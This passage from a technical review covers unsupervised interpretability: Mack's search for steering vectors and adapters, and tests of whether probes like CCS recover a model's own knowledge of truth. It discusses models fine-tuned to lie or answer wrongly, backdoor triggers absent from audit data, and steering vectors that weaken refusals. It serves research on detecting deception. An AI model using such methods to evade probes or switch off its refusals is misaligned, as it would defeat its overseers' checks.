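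$n$ is the number of prompts, which can be one, and $I_i$ is the set of tokens included, by default all of them. The length of $\theta$ is fixed at $R$ because otherwise the optimiser could usually increase the change just by making the vector longer. The formula does not use a concept, a correct answer or a desired text.

The exponent $p$ determines whether the search prefers changes spread over many tokens or concentrated on a few. Suppose one vector moves the target activations of four tokens by 2 each, while another moves a single token by 3 and leaves the other three alone:

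| Changes at the four tokens | Sum with $p = 2$ | Sum with $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 81 |

The first vector scores higher with $p = 2$, and the second scores higher with $p = 4$. Mack recommends using either 2 or 4. Larger values tended to give vectors that either had no meaningful effect or made the model produce gibberish.

The exponent $q$ mostly serves to make optimisation easier. At a random starting point the changes are tiny, and raising them to the fourth power makes the slope of the objective almost zero. For a change of 0.01 at one token, the slope is 0.000004 with $p = 4$ and $q = 1$, but 1 with $q = 4$. Mack therefore sometimes sets $q = p$. With a single prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which vector is best, because taking a root preserves the order, but with several prompts $q = 1$ gives more weight to the prompts that change most, so it can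 affect the choice.

By default, Mack puts the source layer at layer 8 and the target layer eight layers before the end. A long distance between them is useful because a network computes many intermediate results that soon stop mattering. A later post, *Deep causal transcoding* (December 2024), explains that the effects of unimportant directions die out over many layers, so measuring far downstream filters them out. It also argues against too long a distance, because this takes more compute and a very deep network may erase a direction or reuse it for something else.

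### Finding more than one vector

The objective has many local peaks, and gradient ascent climbs to one near its random starting point. Mack treats this as an advantage, hoping that different peaks correspond to different behaviours. Several runs could end at the same peak, so the method can require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones. Mack found this useful for getting variety, especially on larger models, but it slows the search because the vectors come one after another and each could take 100 to 1,000 optimisation steps.

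Requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones introduces errors if the model's features are not at right angles. Suppose two features lie 60 degrees apart and the search has found the first exactly. The next vector must be perpendicular to the first feature, so its cosine similarity with the second can be at most 0.87. These errors can accumulate as more vectors are added.

Orthogonality doesn't guarantee different behaviours either. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes starting from one of these vectors and constructing others, all orthogonal, that had very similar effects. A hundred orthogonal vectors may therefore represent far fewer than a hundred behaviours. This doesn't show that Mack's search usually returns duplicates, because the procedure deliberately looked for similar effects.

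### How long the vector should be

The length $R$ is the hardest setting to choose. If it is too small, the model writes what it would have written anyway, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, an intermediate "Goldilocks" value gave text that was fluent and clearly different from the model's normal output, though Mack had worried at first that no such value would exist.

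The recommended range, from 0.1 to 10, is wide enough that each new model needs its own tuning. Within the workable range, Mack expects small values to pick out the more important features but require more computing to find different peaks, and larger values to give more varied but less meaningful behaviour.

Asked about automating the choice of $R$, Mack suggested plotting the variety of the steered texts against it. Variety should be near zero for small $R$ and then rise sharply. The best value would be where the rise begins, since the most varied texts are probably incoherent. Failing that, one could train a language model to pick $R$, or try many values and have another model flag the odd results.

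### Why an intermediate length works

Mack's explanation is that trained networks damp random disturbances. Random vectors of the same length as the successful ones mostly changed nothing or only led the model to reword its usual answer. Mack also had the impression that random vectors of intermediate length never produce text that is both fluent and different in substance. If most directions do so little, a short vector with a large effect must point along something that later layers use. Mack generalized this into the principle that high-impact features are structurally important.

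The contrast with random vectors is less surprising given the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a behaviour switches on when the push along one direction reaches 1. A vector pointing in that direction needs a length of 1. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any given direction, so it would need a length of about 45. Nearly all of that push would be in other directions and could ruin the text before the behaviour appeared.

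The evidence on random vectors in the original post is informal. Mack reports an impression from experiments and supplies code with random vectors of equal length, but gives no measurements of how often each kind of vector changes the content. A larger effect on the target layer would prove little, because the optimiser selected the vectors for that effect. The evidence for the principle is that the texts stay fluent and change in recognisable ways.

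Like the variance criterion, this principle depends on the scale of the activations. In the earlier example, where activations along one direction double and the later weights halve, a vector of fixed length along that direction has half the effect. This rescaling would make PCA more likely to return the direction and Mack's search less likely to find it.

Later work supports the claim about damping. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that gradually change the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changes within a region and then changes sharply at its boundary. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper as training proceeds or models get larger. So networks acquire the damping in training, as Mack's explanation requires. *Activation plateaus* describes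 the same pattern, which would account for a narrow range of useful lengths.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how disturbed activations change as they pass through a model. They made artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones. At many layers the artificial activations shrank, whereas real ones usually grow. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow more like real ones, which suggests that the model had moved them back to where its activations normally lie. In their account, real activations sit in separate basins, regions that draw nearby activations in, and steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another.

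This account also suggests that a single $R$ can't suit every token equally well, because activations start at different distances from the boundary. When Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each case, so that the activation landed in the basin for Chinese, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than with a fixed strength. But they had chosen the target language in advance, and whether the method helps with an unnamed behaviour is untested.

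### Whether the later layers treat these directions specially

A direction may have a large effect on later layers without being meaningful. If the model were more sensitive along some axes than others but otherwise responded only to the size of a change in its activations, a mixture of two effective directions would work as well as either one alone, and the optimiser could return the mixture instead.

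Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an activation in layer 2 towards a direction, keeping its length fixed, until the change near the end of the model reached a threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the pushes along the two directions, each divided by the push needed when that direction acts alone. They fitted the threshold with the curve

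$$x^k + y^k = 1$$

With $k = 2$, mixtures are as effective as the pure directions. With a larger $k$ they are less effective, so the later layers respond more strongly to the pure directions. The last column below, calculated from the exponent, shows how much further one must push an even mixture of two equally effective directions to get the same effect as either one alone.

| How the directions were found | Mean exponent $k$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
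|---|---|---|
| Difference of means between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Mack's objective | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Top principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

This is the best quantitative support for Mack's principle so far, but the effect is small and the interval for Mack's directions almost reaches 2. The true effect may be larger, because the exponent falls when directions only roughly match the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exact feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and tilting them lowered the exponents towards 2.

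The principal components in this test came from ordinary web text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to PCA on contrast pairs. But it shows that later layers aren't necessarily specially tuned to the directions along which activations vary most. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary attempts to search for high exponents directly, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

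### Step-by-step arithmetic

Mack's clearest numerical result comes from Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small model that had not been trained as a chat assistant. The prompt contained a solved problem followed by an unsolved one. Both defined $a$ and $b$ as sums of two small numbers and asked for the product of $a$ and $b$. The solved problem gave only the final answer, which encouraged the model to answer the next one without working through the steps. On test problems with other numbers, the unsteered model was right 11% of the time.

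Mack trained 32 vectors on this single prompt, and 7 of them made the model work through the problem in steps. One raised accuracy on the test problems, which used new numbers, from 11% to 63%, though the style of reasoning varied. On the training prompt, where the correct product was 99, the model with this vector first repeated 80 from the solved example. It then explained the calculation, got 11 and 9 for the two sums, and multiplied them correctly. On a test problem, it wrote the whole calculation in one line.

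The experiment tested whether a search could find step-by-step reasoning, by then a well-known technique, without being given it as a target. The search found it more than once. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. The prompt had discouraged the model from showing its working, so the starting accuracy of 11% was low and doesn't represent what the model could do when asked to reason. The test problems also used the same format as the training prompt. Mack scored the answers by searching for the correct product in any of three set phrasings, which could miss correct answers worded differently.

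The experiment also shows that a large change in later activations can come with a useful change in behaviour. The optimiser had no information about whether the answers were right. Writing out the steps was just one behaviour that differed a lot from answering immediately.

### Uninteresting vectors and a replication

Users of the method should expect to discard most of the vectors it returns. In an experiment on a larger chat model's refusals, Mack trained 32 vectors and singled out four as interesting. Most of the others only made the model reword its refusal. Some vectors weakened refusals, both in this experiment and in a later replication.

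That replication, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, was a four-day course project by two people who described themselves as beginners. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, and trained 128 vectors with the source layer about a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer about three quarters of the way through. Several vectors made the model answer in another language, such as German, Vietnamese or Chinese. The effect was rough. For example, when asked how many legs a dog has, the model replied in broken German with an English word in it. Two other vectors made the model respond like a crisis helpline to almost anything, including a question about the nearest airport.

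The project also tested Mack's idea of choosing $R$ from a plot. It used a second language model to check whether the texts were comprehensible. Comprehensibility began to fall above $R = 0.55$, and beyond about 0.9 most texts were nonsense. The score for variety peaked at 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value the two had picked by eye.

The score is puzzling because it doesn't behave like the average similarity between the texts, which is how they define it. Average similarity should be highest when $R$ is too small to change anything, but their score dropped on both sides of its peak, more like a measure of variety. It also stayed low at large $R$, where they had expected noisier texts to differ more. They attribute this to always choosing the most probable next token, which makes a disrupted model repeat itself. The replication is therefore good evidence that the search works on another family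 of models, but weaker evidence for a rule that sets $R$ automatically.

### Steering adapters

A steering vector adds the same change at every token, whatever the text. Some behaviours may need different changes at different points. Mack therefore tried the same objective with an adapter, a small trainable change to a weight matrix. The matrix $W$ is the one that produces the output of the feed-forward block at the source layer:

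$$W' = W + R\,\Omega_B\,\Omega_A^{\top}$$

The matrices $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ are narrow, with $r$ unit-length columns each, and $R$ again sets the scale. When each has a single column, $a$ and $b$ respectively, the adapter adds $R\,(a \cdot m)\,b$ to the block's output, where $m$ is the vector of activations inside the block. So $b$ acts as a steering vector and $a$ determines how strongly it applies at each token. With more columns, the adapter combines several such vectors.

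One adapter for Qwen-1.8B-Base, trained on an arithmetic problem without a solved example, made the model explain its reasoning in Portuguese. It continued to do so on other problems, but its mistakes followed no consistent pattern:

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| (8 + 2) × (9 + 1), used for training | 100 | 17 |
| (1 + 2) × (5 + 3) | 24 | −24 |
| (3 + 3) × (9 + 1) | 60 | 12 |
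| (2 + 8) × (8 + 3) | 110 | 10 |

In the first and last cases, the model added two of the numbers instead of multiplying the sums. In the second, it made up a formula. The language carried over to new problems without the method of calculation. Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors. One would expect this because adapters are more flexible, so they have more ways to produce a large change on the training prompt, and many of these may depend on its details. Mack suggested training on more prompts, or rewarding changes that point the same way in the target layer across prompts.

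### How the aim differs from that of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way to find features without labels. These networks convert each activation into a short list of active features, then reconstruct the activation from that list. As *Interim research report* explains, training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and typically uses text similar to what the language model learned from. This produces a large catalogue of features that occur in that text.

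Mack's search needs only one or a few prompts, because it relies on how the model responds rather than on how often a feature occurs. It can also, in principle, find directions that are inactive in all available text. *Deep causal transcoding* argues that training a sparse autoencoder favours leaving such directions out, since they don't help to reconstruct anything in the training data. This matters for backdoors, whose triggers may never appear in the data an auditor has. Mack acknowledges a gap in the argument, since a model may compute features that track whether a text is unusual, and these could be active on ordinary text too.

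Some evidence suggests that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a 2024 finding that sparse autoencoders for a chat model missed the model's refusal direction when researchers trained them on text meant for the base model. It also cites a 2025 finding that autoencoders with different random starts learn different features from the same data, so their lists of features are less definitive than they look. The same post calls the lack of supervision in Mack's method "a double-edged sword". The search may turn up behaviours nobody would have thought to look for, but someone worried about a particular behaviour can't target it except by choosing prompts where it might matter.

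Mack regards the two methods as complementary, with autoencoders for building a broad catalogue of features and steering vectors for a few high-stakes tasks. An autoencoder takes a lot of data and computing to train, but people can then look up its features for any text. Mack's search needs little data or computing to start, but it has to run again for each new set of prompts, and a person or another model has to read the results, most of which may be rewordings of the usual answer.

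## Whether truth can be told apart from other consistent features

Even if many features pass a consistency test, a search could still be useful, but only if it returns a short list that includes the model's own view of what is true and someone can identify that entry. Burns thinks both conditions can be met, while Farquhar and colleagues doubt both.

### A short list or a long one

Burns argued in 2022 that a model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. Tracking whether a statement is true, and whether a person would call it true, may help a model, but tracking whether Bill Gates would call it true would rarely help unless the prompt calls for it. A search could list such features by finding one with a low loss, then another with a low loss whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns imagines that this would leave one to three yes-or-no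 choices, or two to eight candidates, and thinks even ten choices (1,024 candidates) would be manageable.

Burns also sketches a way to tell, without labels, whether a feature represents the model's own view or what people would say. On a question that no person can answer, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100% if the model can work out the answer.

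Farquhar and colleagues point out that models can represent a great many features, and that some may appear only under particular prompts, so a search could miss them. The agents that a model represents also needn't be human. A very capable system would probably represent what other very capable systems would conclude, and those systems would be just as confident as it is on hard questions. Reasoning often involves imagining that one is wrong, so a model might also represent a near-copy of itself that differs only on the question at hand.

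Neither side has much direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show that CCS could return mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, using a set of claims that implied that stance. They mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes, though most of the researchers were still 90–95% confident in their hypothesis. Burns suspects that current models may represent only something like what a person would say is true. If so, experiments on these models can't show whether a search would find the model's own view rather than human opinion.

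Checking whether a direction represents truth requires questions on which the candidate features disagree, and an independent way to know which answer is the model's own. Truth and common opinion agree on "Paris is in France" but disagree on a popular misconception. The misconception is useful only because someone has already found out that it is false, and with enough such answers one could train a labelled probe instead. The candidates may also disagree on a question that nobody can answer, but then nobody can say which of them is right. Burns's confidence rule is an attempt to get around this problem, and it depends on whether a probe's confidence is evidence that the probe has found truth.

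### Counting probes and counting features

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested the idea that the list of candidate directions is short. Roger ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The tests used only data sets where a labelled probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Mixtures of these directions were often good probes too. Roger therefore estimates that picking the right direction takes at least 20 yes-or-no choices, enough to distinguish about a million candidates.

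Burns replied that the 20 directions may all express the same feature. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three entries separates the texts perfectly, so there are three perfect probes at right angles to one another, but they all classify every text the same way. If the direction (1, 1, 1) were removed from the activations, none of the three could separate true texts from false ones.

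Roger found much the same in the real activations. Removing the direction between the average activations for true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%. So a single direction held all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, although finding it required labels.

I think Burns's reading fits these data better, because probes with 92% and 91% accuracy can disagree on at most 17% of questions.

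The experiment measured how accurate the probes were but not where their answers differed, and only such differences would show that the probes had found separate features. The questions were also so easy that truth and common opinion coincide on them.

Probes with random weights also did well, averaging 75% on some of the easy data sets. A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose each pair difference is a truth component plus unrelated noise spread over many dimensions, and let $r^2$ be the variance due to truth divided by the total variance of the noise. If one picks the better sign, a random direction has an average accuracy of

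$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

This equals 75% when $r = 1$, so truth would account for half of the variation between the two texts in a pair. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a method can tell truth apart from other consistent features, because the data contain hardly any others.

Roger also found that CCS probes are not always consistent on new questions. Their loss on test pairs was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. They often rated both texts of a pair as true or both as false, but accuracy stayed high because they usually gave the correct text a higher probability. Checking consistency on new pairs might therefore rule out some candidates. Burns gives consistency on new questions less weight, because an unsupervised method can train on the questions it has to answer.

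### Negation

Negating a statement should reverse a feature that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this on LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements about several topics, then tested the probes on statements about a topic left out of training and on the negations of those statements. In a further test, they also trained the probes on the unnegated versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another topic.

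| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, further training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, further training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be right on only 17–19% of the negated facts, so the word made some difference, but not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. Labels therefore don't solve the problem if truth and other features always coincide in the labelled examples. Levinstein and Herrmann report that CCS also failed to generalise in basic ways.

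*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure to the model instead. The researchers trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the type of probe made little difference.

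The trend is informative, but to count as a success, a result only had to exceed 0.5, the level of guessing, on the ranking score described earlier. The failures in Llama-2-7B may also be partly due to the training statements. In the same model, Schouten and Bloem used affirmative and negated statements together and found a direction that handled both. In more capable models, testing with negation should at least rule out candidates that ignore "not", but it can't rule out another agent's beliefs, which also reverse under negation.

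### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove prominent irrelevant features before searching for a direction. They average the two activations of each pair and cluster these averages with an algorithm that also determines the number of clusters. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, do the same for the "No" activations, and rescale both sets to unit variance. They then run CCS or PCA as usual.

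The "Banana" and "Shed" example shows why this can work. Averaging the two texts of a pair cancels everything that depends on the answer, including truth, but keeps the added word. The clusters therefore separate "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs. Within the "Banana" cluster, the feature that combines word and answer depends only on the answer, so subtracting each side's mean removes it. Truth remains because it varies from question to question.

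The table gives accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Competing feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Within clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method depends on the nuisance features forming clusters and the correct answer not forming any. If "Yes" were correct for every question in a cluster, subtracting the cluster's mean would remove truth as well. A simulated character's belief would remain along with truth if it, too, had little effect on the cluster means. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge. The method barely changed how much accuracy varied between the default, literal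 and professor prompts.

In a later test, Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to school mathematics problems and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA on Llama 3.1 8B. Mathematics problems differ in many ways, so the professor's opinion may not have determined the clusters.

### Checking a probe with opposite statements

Polarity-aware probing, which Sadiekh and colleagues proposed in November 2025, uses a second score besides the contradiction index described earlier. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be its outputs for a harmless statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be its outputs for a harmful opposite. A consistent probe should give similar values for $s^+$ and $h^-$, and for $s^-$ and $h^+$. The polar consistency score is

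$$\tfrac12\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

The score is negative when the probe's output is higher for the harmless statement with one ending and for the harmful statement with the other. A score near zero is ambiguous. Outputs of 0.92, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.86 for $s^+$, $s^-$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ give 0.0036, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gives exactly 0. The contradiction index distinguishes these cases because it is about 0.20 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

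Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with a meaningless string. Scores got worse only for models that had separated harmless from harmful statements well, which suggests that the successful probes responded to negation. But a probe that detected harmfulness would still pass, and so would one that followed common opinion, since most people would endorse the harmless statements.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

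*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* deliberately separates truth from a model's output by using the models described earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. The researchers made them by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 data sets. Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition task, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The hardest test again trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and tests it on Bob's hard ones.

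A baseline trained on Bob's wrong answers had a ranking score of 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct answers had a score of 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each probe recovered.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, labelled | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs, labelled | 72% | not applicable |
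| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |

Truth could still be read from the activations when the models answered wrongly. A probe trained with labels on Bob's prompts reached a ranking score of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. Finding the direction without labels was the difficult part.

The last column is closest to how CCS is meant to work, because the search covers all the prompts, including those on which the output is wrong. In that test, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap, a ranking score of about 0.58, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. Bob's rule probably acted as a competing feature. The higher figure of 54% required knowing in advance which prompts the model answers truthfully.

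The researchers also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without identifying the truth. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on other questions were by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The method could be useful for flagging untrustworthy answers, but it doesn't supply the correct ones.

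Asking the model directly is another baseline that any probe should beat. Anthropic found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to lie could classify their own statements as truthful or not with an average ranking score of 0.82. The best technique was to ask a model fine-tuned for honesty, which scored 0.88. However, the training had not taught the models to defend their lies in other contexts, so direct questions might work less well on models that had learned to.

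### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues study conditions that an unsupervised search would probably face in practice: features more prominent than truth, training sets in which nearly all examples have the same label, and questions without a definite answer. They assume that researchers have unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a model trained only to predict text.

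| Method | How it works | Labels from an easy task? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own answers serve as examples in the next round of prompts | No |
| CCS, top principal component | As described earlier | No |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A labelled probe trained on comparisons of two numbers | Yes |
| CCS with easy labels | Minimises the CCS loss on the hard task plus a labelled loss on the easy task | Yes |
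| Consensus ensemble | Combines many probes, reversing any that mostly disagrees with the ensemble so far | No |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Combines many probes, giving more weight to those that do well on the easy task | Yes |

The ensembles used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components. Under the easy-task weighting, a probe with a ranking score of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. The study also included simple prompts and random probes as baselines, and methods with correct labels as ceilings. It used labels to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes.

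**Prominent features.** Combining probes could help if truth is one of the later principal components. This may be why ensembles of principal components were the exception on the political statements described earlier. They did not repeat this success on the news comments, where bootstrapped prompting was the only exception. A weakness of combining probes is that it strengthens whatever most of them already detect.

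**Unbalanced training sets.** Someone looking for rare misconduct will have mostly harmless examples. The study used sequences of ten computer commands, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. Some sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had a ranking score above 0.75.

The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, which is high for a probe trained only on comparing numbers. On the 8B model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data. Scores were low even with balanced training sets, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to prominent features such as answer length. Another possible shortcut is that 58% of the safe sequences included at least one command from a weaker model, while none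 of the malicious ones did.

**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgements. The study measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

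$G$ stands for the mathematics scores, $P$ for the political ones, and $\mu$ for their means. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 1, the political scores have a variance of 0.04, and the means are equal, the result is 96%. If both sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%.

Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60% on Llama 3.1 70B, although some had ranking scores above 0.8 on mathematics. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all politically liberal answers as correct.

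These results weaken Burns's proposal to recognise the model's own view by its confidence on questions that people can't answer. A probe may be confident because it tracks a feature other than truth, or because it scores a value judgement as if it were a fact. The proposal could still work with better-calibrated probes, but a confident output from these methods is not a sign of knowledge.

Ensembles and easy labels sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably across the three tests. Easy labels can rule out a candidate that fails on the easy task, but not one that matches truth there and differs from it only on hard questions, as human opinion does. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until one is catastrophic. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, richer consistency rules, or models that deliberately interfere with the search.

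### What would settle the question

Farquhar and colleagues suggest looking beyond consistency, at whether a network represents truth with a different structure from other features. They have tried to find a property that only an agent's own knowledge would have, without success. Burns, too, sees the lack of good tests as the main obstacle.

A decisive test needs a model whose knowledge researchers can establish independently. The test questions must be ones where that knowledge differs from what people believe and is not the most prominent feature. Researchers can independently establish what the quirky models know, but people also know the right answers to the questions used. The stress tests include features that seem more prominent than truth, but they too rely on human judgements for the correct labels.

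Researchers could train a model on invented facts that contradict most of its training text, and confirm that it relies on those facts in unrelated tasks. They could then write prompts that make the common belief more prominent, and use labelled probes to check that activations vary more along the direction for that belief. The search would have to recover the invented facts without using labels, even to choose the sign. Success across many models and prompts would support Burns. A search that returned the common belief, or a list from which no label-free rule could pick the right entry, would support Farquhar and colleagues.

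Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored differently from facts learned in ordinary training, so a second version should not add any facts. It could use questions a model can already answer but people can't yet, such as long calculations, and record the probe's answers before anyone works out the correct ones.

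## Whether a linear approximation between layers is enough

Mack's search adjusts a vector at the source layer over hundreds of steps to increase the change it causes at the target layer. For very short vectors, the later layers respond almost linearly, so a standard matrix calculation can find the directions that cause the largest change without a search. If those directions also make good steering vectors, researchers can cover every pair of layers in a model with little computation. But some behaviours may appear only when the vector is long enough to make the later layers respond nonlinearly. The matrix calculation could miss these behaviours, and finding them would require a search that measures the network's actual response to longer vectors.

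### Reading directions off the Jacobian

Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change at the target layer when one adds $\theta$ at the source layer. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\theta = 0$. For a unit vector $v$ and a small length $R$,

$$\Delta(Rv) \approx R\,Jv$$

The singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into separate channels:

$$J = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

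The right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors at the source layer, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors at the target layer. A short push along $v_i$ moves the target activation along $u_i$, and $s_i$ times as far. For any other unit vector $v$,

$$\|Jv\|^2 = \sum_i s_i^2\,(v_i \cdot v)^2$$

The squares $(v_i \cdot v)^2$ add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the $s_i^2$. It is largest when $v = v_1$, which puts all the weight on $s_1^2$. Among directions perpendicular to $v_1$, $v_2$ gives the largest value, and so on. For short pushes, the right singular vectors therefore solve Mack's problem, including the requirement that each new vector be perpendicular to the earlier ones. $R$ multiplies every change equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

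An example with two entries shows what can go wrong with longer pushes:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \big(0.5\,\theta_1,\; 4\max(0,\,\theta_2 - 1)\big), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output responds gradually to $\theta_1$, but a gate blocks any effect of $\theta_2$ until $\theta_2$ exceeds 1. The gate is closed at zero, so the Jacobian there has a singular value of 0.5 for $\theta_1$ and 0 for $\theta_2$.

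| Length $R$ | Change from pushing along $\theta_1$ | Change from pushing along $\theta_2$ | Direction with the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | $\theta_1$ |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 | $\theta_2$ |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | $\theta_2$ |

A search at $R = 1$ finds $\theta_1$, the same direction the Jacobian gives, while a search at $R = 2$ finds $\theta_2$. The best direction changes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ at about $R = 1.14$, and no mixture of the two does better at any of these lengths.

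Following the nonlinear response doesn't guarantee success either. At $R = 2$, gradient ascent climbs towards $\theta_2$ only from starting points where $\theta_2$ is already above about 1.02, which is a third of the circle. From the other starting points, it ends at the lower peak, $\theta_1$. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 2 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along $\theta_2$. The gate is shut there, so the gradient at the starting point contains no more information about $\theta_2$ than the Jacobian does. A search can work in such a space only if most gates open gradually, and in that case the Jacobian also contains a trace of them. If the derivative for $\theta_2$ at zero were 0.03 instead of 0, $\theta_2$ would appear among the singular vectors, though a long way down the list in a real model.

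### How far the approximation holds in real models

Earlier experiments found that small changes to an activation often have little effect until they cross a boundary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite evidence that this pattern is stronger when the changed layer and the measured layer are further apart. Mack recommends choosing layers that are far apart, so the search operates where a derivative at zero is least reliable for predicting the effects of larger changes.

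The boundaries don't seem to come from single gates like the one in the example. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, the path between two prompts' activations typically crossed only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates switched on or off along it. Most of these switches barely affected the output, so finding the nearest gate doesn't locate the boundary.

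A model can have an exact linear description at one input without responding linearly to steering. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) holds the nonlinear parts of a model constant at their values for a given text. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output embedding to about one part in a million, but only for that text. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output at all. The Swish function, which some of these models use, shows why the two differ. It multiplies a number $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1. At $x = 1$ the gate is 0.73, so the map $0.73x$ gives the exact output. But steering depends on the slope at that point, which is 0.93 because increasing $x$ also increases the gate.

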